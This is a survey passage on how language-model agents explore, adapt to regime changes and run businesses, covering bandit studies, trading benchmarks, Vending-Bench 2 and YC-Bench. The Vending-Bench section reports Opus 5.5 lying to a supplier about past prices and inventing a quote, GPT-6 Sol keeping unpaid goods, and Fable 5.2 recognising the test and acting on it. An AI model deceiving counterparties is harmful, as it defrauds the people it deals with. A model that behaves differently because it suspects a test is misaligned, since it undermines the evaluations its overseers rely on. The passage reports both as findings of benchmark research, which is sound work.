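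More recent models are just as rigid when they can't reason. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek play a two-armed bandit for 100 rounds, 200 times per condition, and allowed only one-token answers. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models at their least random setting chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After a loss, they switched arms only 3% to 9% of the time.

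This rigidity didn't lower the models' expected reward, because the arms were equally good. In a second condition, one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the models chose the better arm in 95% to 98% of rounds. But they almost always tried that arm first, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recovered from a bad start.

### Newer reasoning models

Models from 2026 can match UCB on small bandits, but they still use a limited number of trials poorly. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a three-armed bandit with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, and gave them a running average of each arm's payoffs. When the arms were named with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret was 15% of the maximum possible, the same as UCB's. Qwen3-32B did about as well, and OLMo 3.1 32B did worse, at 29% to 47%.

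Misleading names made these results worse. When the worst of three arms was named "Highest" or something similar, Qwen3's regret rose to between 71% and 90%. Gemini's highest regret was 56%, in a clothing task where the names suggested which item would suit the customer. The models tried more arms when warned about the labels and told to explore. Trading agents choose among well-known companies, so they may also start with expectations based on names.

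Austin and colleagues obtained these figures without noise, when one pull of each arm is enough to find the best one. The figures therefore show that newer models try the alternatives, but not that the models can interpret unreliable results. Qwen3 and OLMo were also far more likely to try another arm after a negative payoff than after a positive one. If trading agents behave the same way, they will reconsider a strategy more readily after a loss than after a profit that was smaller than it should have been.

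*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates collecting evidence from interpreting it to find out what reasoning improves. In the experiment, one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the other three 50% of the time. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to identify the 90% button. An ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people.

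Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from misreading the evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested more powerful models on a harder problem. An agent searches 160,000 possible proteins but can take only 60 measurements, each with a typical error of 7.3%. It starts from a protein that scores 6.87, while the best scores 8.76. It can use each measurement to test a new protein or re-test an old one, and at the end it must nominate one. The table compares five models with a simple script that re-tests its current best protein and tries small changes to it, all on computer-generated data.

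| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Script | 24% | 7.87 |

All five models finished behind the script. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the script (6.36 to 6.09), though the difference may be due to chance.

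Three of the models re-tested far too much, and Karim and Keon tried several remedies on them. Giving the models a summary with the count, average and margin of error for each protein changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, so forgetting earlier results, which may have held GPT-4 back, was not the main problem here. Giving them a list of ten untried proteins worked much better. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different proteins on the real protein data, and DeepSeek V3.1 tested 2.4. With the list, the value of their final choices rose by more than three units.

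These models had run out of new options to try. An ordinary bandit problem can't reveal this weakness because it lists every option in advance, whereas a business has to come up with its own products and prices. Models also often settle too early in other long tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) found this in 38 of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro.

### Reading too much into one result

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and re-tested too little. In 78% of its runs on the generated data, it nominated a protein that it had measured only once. It had often found a better protein but passed it over because noise made the nominated one look better. It lost 0.38 units on average this way, compared with 0.23 for the script.

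To isolate the cause, Karim and Keon replayed the model's runs but used the last round to re-test its leading candidates, which recovered at most about a quarter of the loss. Without the extra measurements, a formula that discounted single high readings gained almost nothing. Longer reasoning did not make up for the missing measurements either, since the model sometimes wrote over 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round. The scripts that did better re-tested a leading candidate in every round.

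Noise makes bad options look good when an agent picks the best of many results. Suppose ten betting methods are all worthless, and each has a 50% chance of winning any even-money bet. After ten bets each, there is an 85% chance that at least one method has won seven or more. An agent that adopts the method with the best record has probably picked a lucky one.

Noise also makes good options look bad. Suppose an agent has two methods, one that wins 55% of its bets and one that wins 50%, and doesn't know which is which. It tries one and loses. The probability that it picked the better method falls only from 50% to 47%, so the agent has almost no reason to switch.

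Many harnesses prompt the model to critique its own work after a failure and revise its approach. This works well in programming, where a failed test shows that the code has a fault. But a bet can lose even when the method behind it was sound, and the model can still write a plausible explanation of what went wrong and change the method.

If the agent in the example switches methods after every loss and keeps its method after every win, it uses the better one only 53% of the time. It then wins 52.6% of its bets, exactly the break-even rate at odds of 1.90. If it had stayed with the better method, it would have made an average profit of 4.5 cents per dollar staked. An agent that starts with a good method has even more to lose, because most changes will make that method worse.

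The agent can avoid much of this damage by reviewing its methods only after a set number of bets, using the number of bets and the average result for each method. It can still check individual bets for execution errors, such as an order for the wrong team, because those don't depend on luck.

### Knowing and doing

Some agents work out the right action and then take a different one, a failure called the knowledge-action gap. Schmied and colleagues measured it by asking the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. The model identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose the arm with the highest score only 21% of the time. It usually chose the best of the arms it had already tried (58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction).

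Nie and colleagues made the task easier by supplying each arm's average and bonus, so the model only had to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest total. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.6%, about the same as with the plain summary and far below UCB's 90.6%.

With smaller models, it can be harder to tell whether the model doesn't know the right action or knows it but fails to take it. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated Schmied and colleagues' test on Qwen 2.5 7B, using three arms. The model mostly struggled to work out the answer, reasoning correctly on only 13.7% of steps. It followed its correct reasoning on 41.6% of those steps.

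The gap doesn't depend on noise. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small, fully visible maze where moves had no random effects. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The averages are rough because the estimated preferences predicted fewer than half of the model's moves, even after reasoning.

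Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide better-controlled evidence on more powerful models. They asked each model for the probability of an event and, in a separate prompt, for a decision with stated costs. They then split the regret of the decision in two:

total regret = loss from a wrong probability + loss from not acting on the stated probability

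Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 70 cents, and the event's true probability is 60%. Buying the contract loses 10 cents on average. If the model estimates 75% and buys, the whole loss comes from the wrong estimate. If it estimates 65% and buys, the whole loss comes from not acting on the estimate, which is slightly too high but still implies that the model shouldn't buy.

In the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 had no regret of either kind when it used a medium amount of reasoning. Without reasoning, its decisions often didn't match the probabilities it stated. Sun and colleagues then gave it the correct probabilities, so that it only had to choose. It chose reliably with reasoning, but still chose wrongly more than 10% of the time without it.

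In harder problems, where the models had to infer the probability from cases with five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost mainly because they estimated the probability incorrectly, even at high reasoning effort. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because the prompt didn't state the rule that linked the features to the outcome, and the models may have assumed a different one.

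Reasoning can therefore close the gap when a model makes one decision with all the evidence in front of it. In a long run, an agent also has to act on conclusions it reached many steps earlier, and the gap reappears in KellyBench's football season.

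## Adapting when the environment changes

In the bandit problems above, each arm's chance of paying out stays the same for the whole game. But customers, competitors and markets change, so an agent that deals with them may have to give up a method that was the best a month ago.

### Kinds of change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys research on agents that learn from experience without further training, and links abrupt, gradual and recurring changes to different kinds of memory. After an abrupt change, such as a rival halving its prices overnight, the agent should drop old evidence quickly. During a gradual change, such as customers slowly tiring of a product, it should give recent results more weight. If old conditions return, as winter demand for heaters does every year, it should keep what it learned under each set of conditions and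 work out which set it currently faces.

Changes also differ in how visible they are to the agent. A shop owner can read about a new sales tax before it takes effect, but has to infer from the shop's own sales that a rival has improved its product. Hidden changes are hard to distinguish from bad luck, since either may cause three slow days in a row. Many changes are partly visible. When a football team is promoted to a higher division, everyone knows about the promotion, but not how well the team's past results against weaker opponents predict its results in the new division.

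A test of adaptation can be much easier than it looks. If a message announces the change, the agent only has to follow it. If the harness clears the history when the change occurs, the agent only has to learn a new task from scratch, as it does at the start of an ARC-AGI-3 game. For Run and Ding, the central case is the one traders face, where the same context contains evidence from both the old and new regimes.

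### Why more history can hurt

Run and Ding write the agent's policy as π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ), the probability of each action aₜ given the latest observation oₜ and the context Cₜ. The parameters θ stay fixed during the run, so the agent can adapt only through Cₜ.

While the environment stays the same, a longer context usually helps. After a change, part of it becomes stale context, meaning earlier evidence that no longer describes the current regime. Run and Ding measure the value of an item c by how much better the agent does with it than without it:

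νₜ(c) = E[Q(Cₜ) − Q(Cₜ without c)]

Q is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. A shop's note that it sells most on Fridays may have a positive value for years, then a negative one once a nearby office closes, even though the note itself hasn't changed. If the office reopens, the note becomes useful again, so an agent can't judge evidence by its age alone.

Stale context does harm partly because old results can far outnumber new ones. An agent with 200 results from before a change and 20 from after it has ten times as much evidence for the wrong conclusion as for the right one. A tendency to copy the most frequent action, as the smallest Gemma 2 model does, would make the problem worse.

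Summaries can hide changes in the environment. A table of each arm's count and average payoff, like the one that seemed to help GPT-4, leaves out when each result occurred. An agent that sees only the table can't distinguish an arm that has always paid out half the time from one that paid out 60% of the time last month and 40% now. Compaction can also lose this information if it turns "this price worked in March" into "this price works".

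### Windows, discounting and change detection

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each round. Option A pays $1 in 60% of the first 200 rounds and in 40% of rounds after that, while option B pays $1 in 50% of rounds throughout. The agent knows B's rate and sees what A pays in every round, even when it chooses B. It chooses A whenever A's average observed payout is at least $0.50.

If the agent averages its full history, then m rounds after the change the average is about

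(200 × 0.6 + 0.4m) / (200 + m)

This falls to 0.5 only when m = 200. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse option for about 200 rounds.

A sliding window uses only the most recent results. If the window covers 40 rounds, then k rounds after the change its average is about 0.6 − 0.2k/40, which reaches 0.5 when k = 20. The agent switches ten times sooner, but it also leaves the better option by mistake more often. The standard error of an average of 40 results is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, nearly as large as the gap of 0.1 between the two options. Even when nothing has changed, the window's average falls below 0.5 by chance about 7% of the time, which makes the agent switch to the worse option.

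| Results in the average | Rounds until the agent switches | Standard error | Wrong choices while nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | About 5 | 0.158 | 17% |
| Last 40 | About 20 | 0.079 | 7% |
| Last 100 | About 50 | 0.050 | 2% |
| All 200 | About 200 | 0.035 | 0.2% |

The best window length depends on how long regimes last. Each wrong choice costs 10 cents on average. If every regime lasts 200 rounds, a 40-round window costs about $3 per regime and a 100-round window about $5. If every regime lasts 2,000 rounds, the 40-round window costs about $17 and the 100-round window about $8. A trader seldom knows in advance how long a regime will last.

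The window limits how long old evidence can do harm. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) uses this limit in a proof. Its algorithm keeps only the last W blocks of results, so W blocks after a change, the window contains only new evidence. By then, the algorithm has very probably found the new best arm.

Discounting keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a factor λ, slightly below 1, in each later round. With λ = 0.966, the last 20 results carry half the total weight, so the agent in the example again switches after about 20 rounds. The standard error is 0.066, slightly smaller than the window's, because older results still contribute. But forty rounds after a change, results from before the change still carry a quarter of the weight, while a 40-round window has dropped them all.

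Change-point detection looks for a break and, when it finds one, discards all earlier results. A simple detector for the example keeps a counter that goes up by one when the option pays nothing and down by one when it pays, but never below zero. The counter stays low while the option pays 60% of the time and climbs once the rate drops to 40%. With the alarm set at 6, the detector takes about 21 rounds on average to detect the change, but it also gives a false alarm about every 126 rounds. With the alarm set at 10, it takes about 40 rounds and gives a false alarm about every 800. The method lets the agent keep useful results during a long stable regime, but this detector works well because it is designed for a drop from 60% to 40%. If the rate fell only to 55%, the alarm at 6 would take about 68 rounds on average to sound, so it would be hard to tell from a false alarm.

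Dynamic regret measures what a slow or mistaken switch costs. In a bandit problem it is

Σₜ (μ*ₜ − μₜ)

where μ*ₜ is the average payoff of the best option in round t and μₜ that of the option the agent chose. Over 400 rounds, the full-history agent earns about $200 on average. Switching at the right moment would have earned $220, so its dynamic regret is about $20. Run and Ding also recommend reporting recovery time, the number of rounds after a change until the agent again earns a set fraction of the best possible reward.

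Frequent change raises dynamic regret even for an agent that always knows when to restart. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) proves an upper bound on this regret for an algorithm that resets exactly at each of M changes over T rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows with √((M + 1)T), so quadrupling the number of regimes, M + 1, doubles it. The simple method of restarting from scratch achieves near-optimal dynamic regret when payoffs depend linearly on known features of each option, according to *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026).

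### Language models after a hidden change

A language model doesn't automatically follow any of these rules, although its harness can apply them, or the model can write code that does. A standard psychology test of how a learner adapts by itself is to swap the rewards of two options without warning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes such a test of Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had been better, and in some runs not at all, even though its training data included a similar task with several reversals.

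Perseveration means continuing to follow a rule that has stopped working. Psychologists often measure it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players match cards by colour, shape or number and the correct rule changes without notice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people made more random errors than perseverative ones, while every model except DeepSeek made more perseverative ones. Gemini and one of OpenAI's models were still accurate overall, so even their perseverative errors were infrequent.

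Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation, although the two-armed bandits in their study never changed. They fitted a simple learning rule to the choices of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. Under this rule, each result moves the estimate for the chosen arm towards the new payoff, typically by 9% to 33% of the gap, and leaves the other arm's estimate unchanged. An agent that learns this way and rarely tries the other arm can notice when its usual arm gets worse but not when the other arm gets better.

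Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested adaptation without noise. Agents handled scheduling requests with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked at a time. The other two always failed, so a single failure was enough to show that a group had stopped working. After turn 15, the second group replaced the first without notice. At turn 40, Ye split each run into three versions. The second group kept working in one version, the first group replaced it in another, and the third group replaced it in the last. The table shows how often the agents completed the task after the split, across 16 runs per model.

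| Model | No change | First group works again | Third group works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it had to find a group that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 handled this best, largely by hedging. After the third group started working, GPT-5.5 made only a quarter of its calls to that group because it often called the others as well. Hedging does little harm when failed calls carry no penalty, but a trader who spread money over every strategy that had ever worked would lose money on the ones that no longer did.

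Ye then told the agents to keep using whichever tool had worked last and to change groups after a failure. Ye's accuracy score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. The two stronger models could evidently adapt but did not do so reliably until Ye gave them a rule. The same rule would do harm in a noisy market, as it did in the earlier example of an agent that switched betting methods after every loss.

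*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bazaar, a test closer to business. A model runs a merchant that competes with three programmed rivals for 24 customers. Each round, it offers every customer a price and a product with three attributes, each at one of five levels. The customer takes the offer that gives the most value for its price. The model sees the winning offer but never the customer's preferences. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers swap the weights they give two of the attributes, at different times and without notice. Each customer then stays for another 40 rounds.

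Ahmed and colleagues compared the share of sales each model won from these customers just before the swap with its share in the last ten rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 3.3 percentage points higher and Grok 4.1 finished 1.4 points higher. The other five models finished lower, by between 3.1 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 19.2 points (GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5). Thompson sampling, a simple algorithm run separately for each customer, took about 30 rounds to return to its earlier win rate of 78%. The best language models recovered in 5 to 15 rounds, but four of the seven were still more than ten points down at the end, and the slowest did worse than Thompson sampling.

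GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had also improved the most before the swap. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that strong early beliefs are hard to revise. The pattern is tentative because it rests on seven models, and a model that improved more from what it learned can also lose more when that knowledge goes out of date.

Judging by their notes, most models noticed within a few rounds that they were losing sales. Those that failed to recover settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting prices and products based on it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore conclude that the models have more difficulty revising their beliefs than detecting the change. Claude Opus 4.6 kept a list of offers for each customer under the heading "ABSOLUTELY IDENTICAL, DO NOT CHANGE". Such a list saves effort in a stable market but becomes outdated as soon as the customer changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much shorter notes, which read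 more like hypotheses. This comparison rests on reading the notes, since no experiment tested whether changing a model's note-taking improved its recovery.

Opus 4.6 earned the most despite adapting poorly. Its win rate fell by 11.9 points, but it made more on each sale, so it earned between $2,570 and $2,976, depending on its reasoning setting, compared with $1,426 for Thompson sampling. Even so, no model earned more than a third of what a merchant with perfect hindsight could have. Neither Ye nor Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, so newer models may recover better.

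When changes recur, an agent can recognise a regime instead of relearning it. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task that rewards this. A model answers "left" or "right" to four invented words, and occasionally all four correct answers flip at once. A learner that knows the two regimes can correct all four answers after one error. *LatentGym* (2026) uses a simpler pattern, a series of bandits in which the best button alternates between red and purple. In one run, Gemini favoured red, missed the alternation and scored zero on four of the ten bandits. This run illustrates a failure, but it doesn't show how often models miss such patterns.

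### Rising and falling markets

In a market, nobody can say exactly when a regime began or which action was best, so researchers compare results from periods of rising and falling prices.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) present FINSABER, a framework for backtests, which replay past data as if it were happening now. They used it to test FinMem and FinAgent, two harnesses in which models such as GPT-4o read prices and news and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Their developers had tested them for six months on five or six companies. When Li and colleagues repeated FinMem's test on Tesla shares, its Sharpe ratio was 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o, compared with the 2.68 its developers had reported.

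Li and colleagues then ran both systems, FinAgent and FinMem, on data from 2004 to 2024 for shares in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, including companies that later disappeared from the market. On randomly chosen shares, buy-and-hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. They also split the results by calendar year, across several ways of choosing shares. They counted a year as rising if the index gained at least 20% and falling if it lost at least 20%.

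| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in rising years | Sharpe ratio in falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both systems did worse than buy-and-hold in both kinds of year. (The paper's text says FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in falling markets, but in these figures its results are slightly worse than buy-and-hold's.) Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious when prices rose and too aggressive when they fell.

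The Sharpe ratio alone can't support that conclusion. An investor who always keeps half their money in safe bonds halves both the return above the risk-free rate and its variability, so the ratio stays the same. Steady caution would therefore have given the agents the same ratio as buy-and-hold. Their lower ratios suggest badly timed trades or trading costs, and FinMem spent five to nine times as large a share on commissions as FinAgent did.

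The two decades of data also include little evidence on falling markets, because only 2008 meets the paper's definition of a falling year. The index lost just under 20% in 2022, narrowly missing the cutoff. The models may remember some of these years from training (a form of look-ahead leakage), but that should have improved their results.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using prices from after the models' training. Each agent started with $100,000 in cash and traded shares in 20 large American companies from March to June 2025, using daily prices, news and company data. Buy-and-hold returned 0.4%. Eight of 13 models did better, returning up to 2.5%, while GPT-5 returned 0.3%. These differences are small compared with the effect of chance. Kimi-K2, for example, averaged 1.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

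Chen, Yao and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the market by running a smaller group of models, including Kimi-K2 and versions of DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, on a falling period (January to April 2025) and a rising one (May to August). No agent beat buy-and-hold in the falling period, but most did in the rising one. GPT-OSS-120B went from the bottom of the ranking to the top, while Kimi-K2 kept a similar position.

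FINSABER's agents, by contrast, also trailed buy-and-hold in rising years. The two tests used different models, harnesses and shares, and StockBench has only one period of each kind, so neither pattern is likely to hold for trading agents in general. A change in ranking also does not show that an agent changed its behaviour, because a model that always prefers riskier shares will tend to do badly in a falling market and well in a rising one.

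### When caution looks like robustness

An agent can also get steady results by doing very little. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on historical cryptocurrency prices under four conditions. The first used the original prices. The second added random price noise of 2% and occasional jumps in trading volume. The third added false breakouts, in which the price seems to start a new trend but then reverses. The fourth planted false signals aimed at popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one. The benchmark scored the models from 0 to 100 on a combination of return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and drawdown.

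Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34.3 under every condition. (The paper's abstract gives eight of 13, apparently by including a version of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning.) Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that these models hardly traded or simply bought and held. An agent that ignores all signals can't be misled by false ones, so the stable scores don't show that the models can cope with manipulation. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score for finding financial information by 26 points but its trading score by only 0.3.

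Five models scored higher and seem to have traded actively. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored between about 46 and 49 in every condition. GPT-4o scored 43.1 on the original prices and 49.1 with the planted signals. Gemma 3 27B had the best score on the original prices, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when the prices were noisy. It recovered to 55.2 with the planted signals, which were supposed to be harder, so part of this variation is probably luck. The trading section had only six tasks, and each model attempted them once.

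Steady scores among active traders have the same two explanations. GPT-5.2 may have recognised the false signals, or it may have followed a fixed strategy that never used them. Yuan and colleagues infer the models' strategies from their scores, which fit both explanations.

A fixed cautious strategy can explain good results in a falling market too. An agent that always keeps half its money in cash loses 10% when the market falls by 20% and gains 10% when the market rises by 20%. The same behaviour looks prudent when the market falls and timid when it rises. This may be why every model in StockBench had a smaller maximum drawdown than buy-and-hold. The agents started in cash and could buy gradually, while the buy-and-hold portfolio was fully invested from the first day.

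Similarly, in Bazaar, Grok 4.1's win rate held up after customers changed their preferences, but by round 40 it was bidding for only 8 of the 24 customers. Its win rate may have held up partly because it had already stopped bidding for many of the customers it could have lost.

An agent's actions are better evidence of adaptation than its score. If the agent with half its money in cash had adapted, it would have kept more of its money invested while prices rose and less while they fell. Ye could measure such changes in behavior directly by counting calls to each group of tools and comparing every altered run with an unaltered one.

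## Tool use and long runs: agents in charge of a business

An agent carries out its decisions through tool calls, and running a business takes hundreds or thousands of them. Mistakes in those calls can lose money even when the decisions are good. Tests with simulated and real businesses help show how often this happens and how often the decisions are at fault.

### From a decision to a completed order

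Suppose an agent runs a vending machine that is about to sell out of cola. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulated year of business, restocking takes five steps:

1. The agent chooses what to look up, such as the stock in the machine, recent sales or the supplier's last price. Each lookup adds to its context, so it can't check everything.
2. It reads the result. If it mistakes the price of a 12-can case for that of a 24-can case, it underestimates its costs by half.
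3. It sends a valid order, with the right product, quantity, address and payment.
4. It confirms that the order took effect. Suppliers may deliver late or go out of business, and the goods they deliver sit in storage until the agent moves them into the machine.
5. It records what it bought, what it paid and whether the supplier kept to the terms. Once the harness has dropped or condensed the old messages, the agent knows only what it wrote down or can look up again.

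An agent can place every order successfully and still buy the wrong things. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent called Mona that Andon Labs put in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup.

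Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, saying the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of it. That would explain buying napkins twice, but not buying the tomatoes.

### How errors accumulate

If each call succeeds with probability r, and errors are independent, the chance of making n calls without an error is rⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of calls right has a 45% chance of making 800 calls without an error.

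| Reliability per call | 100 calls | 800 calls | 3,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 92% | 74% |

A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so by this calculation hardly any agent would finish one without an error. But the formula depends on two assumptions that don't hold for a business.

The first is independence. An agent that writes the wrong price in its notes will read it again before every order, so one mistake leads to many. Suppose errors come only in groups of 20 consecutive calls, while the average error rate is still 0.1%. The 800 calls then form 40 groups, and the chance that none of them contains an error is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. The other 4% of runs each contain at least 20 errors.

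The formula also treats every error as permanent, but many failed calls return an error message, and the agent can try again. If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.01% of calls leave a lasting error. Its chance of completing 800 calls without a lasting error then rises from 45% to 92%.

A business can also make some errors and still make money. Overpaying for one case of crisps costs a few dollars, while paying a dishonest supplier in advance may cost the agent most of its starting capital. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of the agent's chance of success, which depends more on how much each error costs and how soon the agent notices it.

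### A simulated year with a vending machine

Each agent in Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and negotiates with them by email. Some wholesalers try to cheat it by quoting unreasonable prices or supplying something other than what they promised, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Customers may demand refunds at any time. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

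Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with $8,017.59. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place with $16,484.21, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table combines that article's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 with figures from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Most of the figures are averages of five or six runs.

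| Series | Average closing balance, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6 $8,018; 4.7 $10,937; 5 $11,182; 5.5 $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1 $5,422; 5.2 $9,628 |
| Grok | 4.3 $35; 4.5 $3,887; 4.6 $9,047; 4.7 $10,537 |

The record has risen by about $822 a month. The benchmark's developers once estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the current record.

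General capability predicts these scores fairly well from one generation to the next, but poorly among models of the same generation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it earned little more than half as much from the vending machine. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 was only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2.

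Some of the smaller differences may be luck. Opus 5.5 finished $1,947 behind Opus 5, which is within the ±$2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average. The gap of about $10,000 between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is much too large to be luck.

Fable 5.2 scored low partly because, as 新智元 reports, it recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business and an exam question when a customer complained. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also had trouble tracking earlier events, and Andon Labs considers its reluctance to take risks only part of the reason for its low score. Still, a model that doubts whether its customers are real may behave differently in a real shop, so this score is harder to interpret than the others.

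The balances also include money from dishonest dealing. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had made up. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which earned more than either of them, so a model doesn't need to deceive its suppliers to do well. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol earned part of their money in ways that might cause a real company to lose its suppliers or end up in court.

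### Late feedback and short memory

Over a year of running a vending business, an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of that total. Beyond this limit, the harness automatically trims old messages. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, and must decide what to keep.

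*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent by having it run a simulated start-up for a year with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent accepts contracts from six clients, assigns staff to them and pays wages every month. The simulation has no random events. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation, plus a scratchpad where the agent can write anything.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. They pay well, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the advertised payment. The loss comes at least a week after the decision that caused it, which may have dropped out of the agent's context by then. An agent that doesn't write down the client's name can fall for the same offer again.

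Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Seven of the 12 models ended below their starting capital, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three leading models accepted contracts from dishonest clients at about a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never wrote down a client to avoid.

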